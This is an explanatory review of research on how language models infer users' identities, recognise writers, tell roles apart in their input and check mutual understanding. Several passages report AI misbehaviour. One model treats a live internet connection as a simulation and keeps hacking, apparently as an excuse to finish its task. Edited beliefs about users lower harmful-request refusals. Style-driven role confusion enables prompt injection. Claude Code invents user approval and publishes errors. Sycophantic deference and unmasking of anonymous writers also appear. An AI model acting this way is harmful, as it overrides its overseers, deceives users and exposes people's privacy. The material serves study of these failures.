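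Weak clues about who wrote a text add up quickly. Suppose that a million people are equally likely to have written it, and that each clue is twice as likely to come from one particular person as from any of the others. Twenty independent clues multiply the odds on that person by $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the chance that they wrote the text rises from one in a million to about one in two. A 125-word text would need about one clue every six words. Real clues overlap (people who write "whilst" also tend to write "colour"), so a model would need more than twenty.

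### Age, gender, education and income

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-13b-chat, an open chat model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts the probes' accuracy at 94% to 98% and asks how much of it comes from the wording of the conversations. A simple classifier that only counted short strings of text got 92% to 98%, and each probe's score fell within the classifier's margin of error. The classifier did just as well when it used only the user's messages.

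Chen and colleagues had used role-played conversations that deliberately revealed the attribute. If a pretend teenager keeps mentioning homework, a probe can succeed by detecting that the model represents the word "homework", whether or not the model has inferred an age. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out a user model. At least one probe does better in the comparison. In Othello, the probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99% of squares right, against 81% for a classifier that used the player who placed each disc but ignored flips.

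Chen and colleagues also changed how the model represented the user. When they made it represent the user as poor, it planned cheaper trips, even though the words of the conversation stayed the same. This is better evidence because the words alone can't explain the difference.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built a method around such changes. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, and chose 13 attributes. Five were social, such as gender, continent and income. The other eight included the user's mood, trust in AI, and whether the user meant well. The method works like this:

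1. Show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. Record the probability of each answer.
2. Take the model's internal state at the end of the conversation and compress it into 128 numbers.
3. Ask a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation, but add the 128 numbers to its internal state.
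4. Adjust the compression, and the way of adding the numbers back, until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

In symbols,

$$v = A\,h_{\text{conversation}}, \qquad \tilde h = h + Bv$$

where $h_{\text{conversation}}$ is the first copy's internal state, $v$ is the list of 128 numbers, and $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the second copy's state before and after the addition. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The second copy never sees the conversation, so whatever it gets right about the user must have come through $v$.

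The correct answer in this set-up is the model's description of the user, even if that description is wrong. This suits the question, since a user model can be mistaken. Half of the training data was ordinary conversations, most of them between real people and chatbots, and the other half was jailbreak prompts.

Holmov and colleagues then edited the 128 numbers. Pushing them from "male" towards "female", for example, should make the model answer that the user is a woman. In Llama, edits of this kind changed the answer 78% of the time. Equally large edits to the full internal state changed it 21% of the time, and random ones 13%. But an edit aimed at one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases, on average. Qwen's answers were easier to change, and even random edits changed 27% of them.

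The researchers also trained probes on prompts in which the user stated an attribute before making a request. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on more prompts of the same kind, but only about 0.4 on real conversations. Part of the drop comes from scoring the probes on real conversations against the model's own judgment of the user instead of a stated attribute. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that a model represents "I'm a pensioner" in the same way as the hints in a real pensioner's messages.

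When the researchers averaged the 128 numbers over all the conversations, they got something like each model's default user. All three defaults were male, European, middle-income, apolitical, calm and well-meaning, though the models were confident only about well-meaning. The defaults probably reflect who was in the conversations. Anna would have to give some hints that she is a woman before the models represented her correctly.

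A model can also quickly change what it infers about the user. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* (2025) tested this by switching to a user of a different age partway through a conversation. The model's activations usually favoured the new age group within one or two turns, or immediately if the new user announced the change. The shift was fastest when the new user was an adolescent.

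### Recognising a particular writer

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by pasting in part of an unpublished draft and asking who wrote it. She reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her in April 2026 from 125 words about a foreign television comedy. ChatGPT guessed the political writer Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

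Piper had memory switched off, used incognito mode and had put no personal information in her account. In case the app was still passing on her name, she had a friend run the test on his computer and ran it again herself through the API. Claude named her both times.

The passage was clearly the start of a political column, which rules out most people. Piper's other results are harder to explain by genre. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. She had never published film reviews. The application essay did describe competitive debating, which might have helped, and ChatGPT also identified her from it.

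Claude's explanations were often nonsense. It justified its guess about the film review partly by saying that effective altruists famously love the film, which Piper doubts. She thinks the models pick up on tics in her prose, then make up deductions to explain their guesses. This seems likely, because a model can use a pattern without having learned to describe it, and when asked for reasons, it gives the kind people usually give.

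One reader suggested that Claude names Piper because she is known for playing this game with chatbots. By the earlier calculation, Claude needs only ten clues instead of twenty to identify a writer whose chance starts at one in a thousand. Some of Piper's own results fit this explanation. When she tried messages that a friend had posted in a private chat channel, Claude's wrong guesses included Piper herself, though she attributes this to friends picking up each other's habits of speech. Deciding between the two explanations would require giving Claude many passages by similar writers and counting how often it wrongly answers "Kelsey Piper". Without that count, a run of correct answers is hard to interpret.

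Another reader gave Claude her passage, and it first guessed Alexander and Yglesias. The reader noticed that most of the wrong guesses came from a list of favourite writers in the account's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

Patrick Stevens, who calls himself one of the most minor personalities to have written on the internet, repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). He gave Opus 4.7 two new paragraphs about a wrestling move from Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a sport he had hardly mentioned online, and it reliably named him. A bias towards Piper can't explain that. However, he also said in the prompt that another Claude had already identified him, which implies that the writer is someone the model could identify. The prompt without the two paragraphs did not produce his name. Other people who tried had mixed results, and some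 of them thought that their subject matter had identified them more than their style.

Claude Opus 4.8, the next version, refused Stevens's request much more often, and when it did guess, it never named him. Another blogger had to persuade it over four turns before it would guess who wrote one of his posts. His name wasn't among its first twenty guesses, although Opus 4.7 had named him from the same post straight away. Opus 4.8 did identify him correctly from a different post. Anthropic may have trained it not to identify people, or it may be worse at the task. We can't tell which from the refusals, because a model can represent who wrote something and still decline to say so.

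### Why most people are still safe from this

Claude couldn't name Piper's friends who publish little under their own names, as the compression argument predicts. Suppose, using invented figures, that storing one author's habits takes 10,000 bits and that knowing them saves 0.05 bits on each token the author wrote. The habits are then worth storing only if the training text includes more than 200,000 tokens by that author. Piper has published far more than that, but most people haven't come close. If someone wrote that much under a pseudonym, the model may have learned their style without a real name to go with it.

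A group of friends who write alike can pass the threshold together even if none of them does alone. Claude's wrong guesses may have been so close because it recognised the group and then named the members whose writing it had read the most.

A model with web access can look up information about a writer instead of relying on what it remembers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, after removing details that directly identified them. The agents correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. In tests of matching accounts to people or to other accounts, the best language-model method found up to 68% of the matches at the same 90% precision, while the best older method found almost none.

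All 338 users had linked their forum profile to their LinkedIn page, so they weren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that such people are probably easier to find than most. But these agents worked mainly from facts that people had let slip about their jobs and interests, rather than from writing style, so having published little protects people less than it did in Piper's tests.

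### Recognising other language models

The writer may be another program. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, gave models a single answer written by one of nine language models and asked which family the writer belonged to. The options were Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and "cannot identify".

They report that models are best at recognising their own family. On mathematics answers, for instance, the GPT models scored 0.37 for recognising GPT and at most 0.04 for any other family. The score is F1, which combines the share of GPT's answers that the model caught with the share of its "GPT" verdicts that were right:

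$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that answered "GPT" every time would correctly label all of GPT's answers, so its recall would be 1. Two of the nine writers were GPT models, so if all nine wrote the same number of answers, its precision would be 2/9. That gives an F1 of 0.36, almost the same as the real score. Mistral had only one model in the test, so always answering "Mistral" would score 0.20. The Mistral model scored between 0.16 and 0.21 on the three sets of questions for which the paper shows detailed results. These models may have recognised themselves, but we would expect the same scores if they mostly named their own family regardless of who wrote the answer.

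The other main result is less open to this objection. Models identified the writer of 33.8% of answers when the writer was a model released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% when it was released later. Picking one of the six options at random would get about 17%. So models seem to recognise other models the way they recognise journalists, by having read a lot of their work. Choi and colleagues suggest that other model families recognised GPT more often than they recognised each other because the web now contains so much text by GPT models.

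When the researchers told a model who its partner was, it used the information. In one test, a model explained mathematics problems to another model that had to solve them. Telling the explainer who the solver was improved the accuracy of weak solvers by up to 10%, apparently because the explanations became more structured, but made little difference to strong solvers. Knowing the partner's identity also helped models write what a particular judge would like and find ways around a particular model's safeguards. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

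### Taking the real internet for a simulation

Models also have to infer whether there is anybody on the other side. Anthropic's safety tests include hacking exercises against invented companies. The prompts for some of these exercises said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines how the models interpreted the evidence.

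Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When scanners from real security companies installed a program it had uploaded, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. Investigators later showed the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. It had described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of them and hadn't addressed the question in the rest.

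The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the mistake somewhat, because nobody had told the fresh copies that they were in a simulation. Someone who has good reason to expect a realistic exercise should discount realistic details, but only up to a point. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. Seven independent pieces would then make the real world more likely, since $3^7$ is 2,187. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, so it had many chances to come across such evidence.

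An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a full replica of the internet. It later worked out that this was wrong and stopped.

Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5 was simply mistaken. When investigators added signs in reruns that the systems were real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but carried on about as often as before. It gave up its original plan every time only when it was told explicitly that it was connected to a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. What it wrote about its surroundings may therefore have been partly an excuse for finishing the task. Either way, a few words at the start about who or what was on the other side influenced the model more than hours of evidence did.

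### When the answer depends on who is asking

It is useful for a model to adapt its explanation of descaling to a child or an engineer, but less obviously useful for it to change its answer to an arithmetic problem based on who is asking. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* (2026) describes an experiment on the model that Chen and colleagues had used. In each of 1,000 conversations, the model had correctly answered a school mathematics problem, and the user insisted on a wrong answer without arguing for it. The experimenter edited the model's internal state to make it represent the user as more or less educated, and counted how often the model accepted the wrong answer. In a follow-up, the model was wrong and the user was right.

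| Inferred education of the user | Gave in to a wrong correction | Accepted a right correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not edited | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| Edited upwards | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 points |
| Edited downwards | 39% | 64% | 25 points |

Random edits of the same size made almost no difference. The last column shows how well the model told good corrections from bad ones. When it represented the user as educated, it accepted nearly every correction and barely distinguished good from bad. When it represented the user as uneducated, it distinguished them as well as usual but accepted fewer overall, so someone with less education would have had more trouble getting a real mistake fixed.

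One commenter thought this was reasonable, since a coding assistant should defer more to a good programmer than to a beginner. But by the figures in the table, treating a user as educated leads to more correct final answers than treating them as uneducated only if more than about 62% of their corrections are right. The experimenter gave a better reply, that when a claim is easy to check, the user's education might affect whether the model checks it again, but the check should decide the answer. The model's replies were shortest when it gave in most, so it probably wasn't checking. However, Llama 2 is a weak model from 2023, and nobody has shown that current models defer more to educated users on arithmetic.

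Giving in like this is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. The UK AI Security Institute found that models agree more with users who seem more committed to their position. For example, "Is this true?" gets a more balanced answer than "I believe this is true." Telling a model to rephrase the user's message as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

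UK AISI suggests that models infer how committed the user is. They might instead be reacting directly to the phrasing, because in ordinary text a confident statement often precedes agreement and a question precedes an answer. The remedy would work either way. Distinguishing the two explanations would require editing the model's representation of the user's commitment without changing the wording, as the Llama experiment did with education.

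An inference about the user can also affect whether a model helps. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of harmful requests, of which it normally refused 98%. After they edited its internal state to represent the user as well-meaning, it refused 62%. Editing its representation of the user's gender had no more effect than a random edit.

Researchers have concluded that refusal depends on who the model takes the user to be as well as on the request. The result is real, but it can be read another way. When someone asks for help with a crime, the request is usually the only sign of bad intentions, so the model's estimates of the user's intent and of the request's harmfulness will nearly always rise and fall together. Editing one may well edit the other too. Requests that are innocent from some people but not from others, such as the same question about a lock from a locksmith and from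 a burglar, would separate the two estimates better.

### Famous users

The most direct evidence from recent models comes from *User awareness in frontier models*, which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published with the research organisation Transluce in August 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in what the model reads. The researchers used this to give Claude 280 identities, each with a short note of the person's name and work. They compared 70 well-known people in AI with 70 invented people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented members of the public. They asked the same questions under every identity, and none of the questions had anything to do with who was asking.

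With the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said it would in a dilemma, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average differences are tiny, but the differences for some individuals were larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to respond with suspicion when she made a borderline request. With Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus argument, Claude was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help. The researchers stress that these results are not evidence about the people themselves, and there is no sign that any of them asked for special treatment.

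The comparison groups make it unlikely that any extra detail would have had the same effect, although *Who's Asking?* (2025) notes that irrelevant text often distracts language models. The invented people at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, and the celebrities hardly affected Claude's confidence about the dilemmas. Claude must therefore have been using something it had learned about these particular names, but nobody knows what. Text about AI safety researchers often describes them testing models and finding fault, so a model that has read a lot of it might continue a conversation with one of them in a more doubtful tone. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the biggest shifts on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came with Eliezer Yudkowsky instead of Askell.

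Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from several companies. 22 of the models were less confident about how they would act than they were with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing so in 30% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3% of cases, but their answers still shifted, so someone who read only the reasoning would usually miss the effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception and mentioned the user in 63% of cases.

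None of these shifts did obvious harm, and Claude refused famous people about as often as anyone else. The shifts matter more for testing. Developers usually fill their safety tests with made-up names and companies, so they can't see from those tests how a model treats the real people it has read about.

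## Whether models keep track of who said what and what is shared

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. The email addresses that shifted Claude's answers were a few tokens in such a sequence. People hear others through their ears and rarely confuse what they hear with their own thoughts, but to hold a conversation, a model has to infer who wrote each part of the text and which information both it and the user have.

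### One stream of tokens

Suppose Anna asks an assistant why limescale keeps building up in her kettle, and the assistant looks up how hard her local water is. Before the model answers, the chat software combines everything into a single text and labels each part with a role tag. The tags mark the developer's instructions as coming from the system, Anna's question as the user's, the model's notes as its own reasoning, and the water company's web page as the output of a tool. A final tag opens the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there. The software normally stops users from typing these tags.

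*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that role tags began as a formatting trick. In 2020, people typed "User:" before a question and "Assistant:" after it so that GPT-3 would answer instead of adding more questions. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, software began adding the labels for them. Developers later introduced tags for tools and reasoning. Models are now supposed to put the system's instructions above the user's and to treat a tool's output as information, not orders.

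### Style can outweigh the tag

In ordinary conversations, text inside a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the tag or the style. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues took passages from web pages and made five versions of each, one each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. They then trained a linear probe to tell from a model's activations which tag surrounded a token. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could only learn the effect of the tag.

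The researchers tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the assistant's. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85%, and the probe gave it a 2% probability of coming from the user.

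They repeated the test on four open models, using user messages from 200 real conversations, first with the correct tag and then with a tool tag.

| Model | User tag: probability of "user" | Tool tag: probability of "user" | Tool tag: probability of "tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

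If the tag determined the result, the middle column would be near zero and the last column near 100%. The security consequence, known as prompt injection, is that a model may follow instructions in material it was only meant to read.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model has a single internal feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate. The results fit that account, but they don't show that the model keeps no separate record of the tag. It might record the tag in a way this probe doesn't detect, just as Othello-GPT recorded pieces as "mine" and "yours" while researchers were looking for black and white. The probe's scores did predict how models acted on a text, but a text that sounds more like a user could also affect behaviour in ways that don't involve this feature.

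Models' use of style is unsurprising, since inferring authors from how they write already helps in pretraining. Role tags come later, in training data where the tag and the style nearly always match. A model that relies on style gets almost the same loss there as one that relies on the tag, so training does little to shift it toward the tag.

### Shortcuts in learning roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found other cues that models can use instead of the tag. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system prompt set a task and the user's message could be read either as material for that task or as a request. For example, the task was to say whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply was "Hypothetical".

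The model learned to give such replies, but its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message. It had learned which kinds of task to treat as instructions, regardless of where they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced the problem.

The model also relied on how close an instruction was to the start of the text. In one test, putting a few general sentences like "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction cut the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Blank tokens had a similar effect, and so did changing only the numbers that mark each token's position. Putting general sentences after the instruction did much less harm. Ye and colleagues similarly found with their probes that text looked less like part of the system prompt the further it was from the beginning. Inserting more system tags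 made no difference.

Training a model to resist misuse can even make it less sensitive to roles. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a system prompt that told it to refuse certain requests, then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Only the developer, who writes the system prompt, is entitled to lift it. The ordinary model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it was in the system prompt. After fine-tuning meant to teach the model whose instructions take priority, those rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The fine-tuned model would have passed a test that put the sentence only in the user's message.

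Wang and colleagues argue that if shortcuts are fixed one by one, models will just learn new ones, because the tags are a weak signal. They got better results by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message, so that every token's position shows which of the two it belongs to. They used small models, mainly Llama 3 8B with checks on Gemma 2 9B, so the results show how role learning can go wrong but not how often it does in today's assistants.

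### When Claude answered itself

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from January. In one, he had asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It found five bad typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied that he had written the message.

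In the other case, Claude failed to find some flight prices and asked whether it should search again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, saying "That's enough, thanks!" and that it would check the remaining routes by hand.

In an April follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer blamed the software around the model. If the software had labelled Claude's words as the user's, the model would have been right, given its input, to say the user wrote them. But after the post spread, people reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. The mistake also seemed to happen more often in conversations near the length limit. An update to the post leaves the cause open.

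Ye and colleagues think the model is at fault and cite cases like these as role confusion. Their account explains how Claude could mistake "That's enough, thanks!" for a user's message, since it sounds like one, but not why Claude wrote it. Pretraining may be the reason, because a base model learns to continue both sides of a dialogue and has to learn later to stop after the assistant's turn.

Dwyer's screenshots show only what the interface displayed. The exact token stream from one of these conversations would settle much of the dispute. If a user tag came before the message, we would still need to find out whether the software or the model put it there. If the message was inside the assistant's turn, the model misread a correct label. In either case the result resembles self-delusion, since Claude took its own choice as evidence of what the user wanted.

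### Recognising its own words

Models can sometimes tell that they didn't write something attributed to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident.

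Lindsey then repeated the test but added a pattern of activity representing "bread" to the model's internal state before the word appeared. This time Opus 4.1 accepted the word as one it had intended. The text was identical in both versions, so the model must have used its earlier internal state to decide. It may simply have checked whether that state made "bread" a likely next word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and some other models showed it more weakly. Lindsey stresses that this kind of ability is highly unreliable and still usually fails.

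In other cases a model can judge who wrote a text only from the text itself. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (June 2026), Asvin G. showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. But it was about as likely to answer yes for summaries by its own base model, so it was recognising text that it could have written. According to earlier research the paper cites, base models can't recognise their own output, so the ability seems to come from post-training.

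Asvin G. then had the model write and judge summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. As the ordinary Assistant, the model claimed the librarian's text as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

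For the more unusual characters, the best predictor of these judgments was

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{character}}(\text{text})$$

where $H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads the text in that role. If the text is easier to follow as the pirate than as the Assistant, the pirate is likely to claim it. Asvin G. interprets this as a comparison of two hypotheses, "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this". For seven of the eight most unusual characters, the Assistant was among the three best points of comparison out of 23. The evidence is a set of correlations in one model, and the paper doesn't identify the mechanism.

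Recognition by style would also help explain Dwyer's cases. A model that recognises the Assistant's usual style will tend to disown anything it writes in another style, including a cheerful message in its user's voice. Lindsey's method wouldn't have this weakness, because it depends on what the model was about to write, but nobody has shown that models use this method in long working sessions.

### How people check that they understand each other

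In Clark and Brennan's account, what one speaker says becomes common ground only when the other gives some evidence of having understood it, so knowing who said something isn't enough to tell whether it is shared. The evidence can be a nod, an "mm-hm", a reply that fits, or continued attention. If Anna says "use the blue one" and her guest reaches for the blue kettle, the guest has given enough evidence of understanding her.

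People need to understand each other only well enough for their current purpose. They repeat a phone number digit by digit but don't ask what someone meant by a vague remark about the weather. They also try to keep their combined effort low, so how much they check depends on how hard it is to check and how much harm a misunderstanding would do.

The computer scientist David Traum divided this process into grounding acts, listed in *Conversational Grounding* (2024). A speaker can introduce something, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, or ask the other person for an acknowledgement or a repair. Repair means fixing a problem in what someone said, heard or understood. People start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to a survey of twelve languages cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026). They start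 fewer through a text interface, and fewer still when they know a program chose the words. A chatbot's users may therefore let more misunderstandings pass than they would with a person, so it is more important for the model to check.

### How rarely models ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and fundraising. At each of the expert's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write a reply from the conversation so far, then compared it with the expert's own.

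| Setting and act | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Support: follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Support: acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Support: clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% |
| Teaching: follow-up questions | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Teaching: acknowledgements | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Teaching: clarifying questions | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Fundraising: follow-up questions | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Fundraising: acknowledgements | 6.1% | 1.8% |
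| Fundraising: clarifying questions | 0.3% | 0% |

On average, GPT-3.5's replies were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to how they were counted. A message counted only if it did nothing but acknowledge, so "I understand" followed by advice was excluded.

The model also asked questions at different points than people did. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask when necessary raised its rate of follow-up questions in the support conversations to 42.3%, well above the human rate, but improved their timing only slightly. Its few clarifying questions matched the human ones no better than chance. Poorly timed questions add effort without preventing many misunderstandings.

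Models also asked few questions in records of real use. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat and Bing Chat conversations with OpenAI models. They report that the models asked for clarification in 2% of turns, compared with 6% for users, and asked follow-up questions about one-sixteenth as often as users did.

The first comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because human assistants in a third set of conversations, mostly about bookings, also asked for clarification in 2% of turns. What happened afterwards is stronger evidence. Users' rates of correcting and rephrasing add up to about 23% of their turns with the models, compared with 7% with the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. In WildChat, the chance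 that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% at the start of a conversation to 30% after another such turn.

The researchers then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. For some, such as "I need to remove a heart", the model should ask a question first, and for others it should simply answer. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3.1 models. The models scored 23% on average. They almost never asked questions, so they got 96% right when no question was needed and 2% when one was. A model that never asked would score about 25% if the four categories of request were equally common.

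RIFTS probably overstates the problem, because a classifier decided which requests needed a clarifying question by predicting how users would continue. It labeled "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though many people would be happy with a list of common causes. When the researchers used a similar classifier to tell Llama 3.1 8B when to ask, the model's score rose to 54%, so it could ask suitable questions once it was told when to ask them.

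### Requests spread over several messages

If a model doesn't ask for missing details, the user may still supply them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use these later details. They split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

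All 15 models did worse when the task was split across several messages than when they got it all in one, by an average of 39%. The models included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On programming tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4% to 68.1%. Models kept 95% of their original performance when all the reworded pieces were listed in one message, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

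The researchers ran each task ten times and used two measures,

$$A = S_{90}, \qquad U = S_{90} - S_{10}$$

where $S_{90}$ and $S_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. $A$ shows how well a model does on a good run and $U$ how much its runs differ. When the task came in pieces, $A$ fell by 16% and $U$ more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did so depended much more on chance.

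Part of the reason is that they answered too early. A model that hasn't been told about the melting may answer as if there were none, then build on that answer when the missing fact arrives. Long replies contain more such assumptions, and Laban and colleagues suggest that these assumptions blur which requirements came from the user and which came from the model. This is another failure to keep track of who said what, even with every tag in place. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were about a third longer.

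A test with GPT-4o roughly measures how much the earlier conversation matters. On four of the tasks, the model scored 90.9% with all the pieces in one message and 59.1% with the pieces spread over several. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, which also gave the model an extra attempt, the score rose to 76.6%. The remaining gap of 14 points therefore seems to come from what was already in the conversation, including the model's own premature answers.

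Newer models have improved only a little. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the tests and found that accuracy dropped by 33%, compared with 39% in the original tests. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

The simulated users may account for some of the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumptions, and attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, not a lack of ability. Real users do correct models in the chat records, but they also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.1, GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on requests that changed during the conversation, and found accuracy up to about 30%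 lower than when the request came in a single message.

Splitting a task can also harm performance just by changing its wording. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. For some of them, much of the loss appeared when the researchers rewrote the question as a set of conversational clues, even if all the clues came in one message.

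### "Are you sure?"

When a misunderstanding comes up, the user can challenge the answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 mathematics problems, roughly half of which lacked the information needed to solve them. The right response to those was to say that information was missing or to leave the unknown quantity in the answer. The researchers then challenged every answer by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the specific answer was correct, or suggesting that it should be 36, which was never the right answer.

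| Model | Solvable problems right | Unsolvable problems right | Kept a right answer to a solvable problem after "Are you sure?" | Corrected a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% when the user suggested 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 95% | 18% | 57% | 45–52% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | At least 97% | About 5–10% |
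| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 64% | About 20–30% |

A useful challenge makes a model reconsider its wrong answers and keep its right ones. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. The DeepSeek model corrected many mistakes but also gave up 43% of its right answers. Claude came closest to the ideal, as long as the user didn't suggest a number. These results suggest that users would have to learn how each model responds to doubt, as people do with a particular friend. All five models are now old, and Mistral 7B was small even for its time.

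Some wrong answers mentioned the missing information. A simple classifier with 75% accuracy found such mentions in 70% of Claude's wrong answers to unsolvable problems and 42% of Phi-4's. In those cases, the model could have asked a good clarifying question but gave a number instead.

### What pretraining, post-training and missing information explain

Pretraining probably makes models more inclined to answer than to ask clarifying questions. Shaikh and colleagues cite evidence that base models already tend to follow instructions, perhaps because so many web pages explain how to do things. Someone writing an article about kettles can't ask each reader which one they have. But people on forums often ask questions like this, so the training data also includes many clarifying questions.

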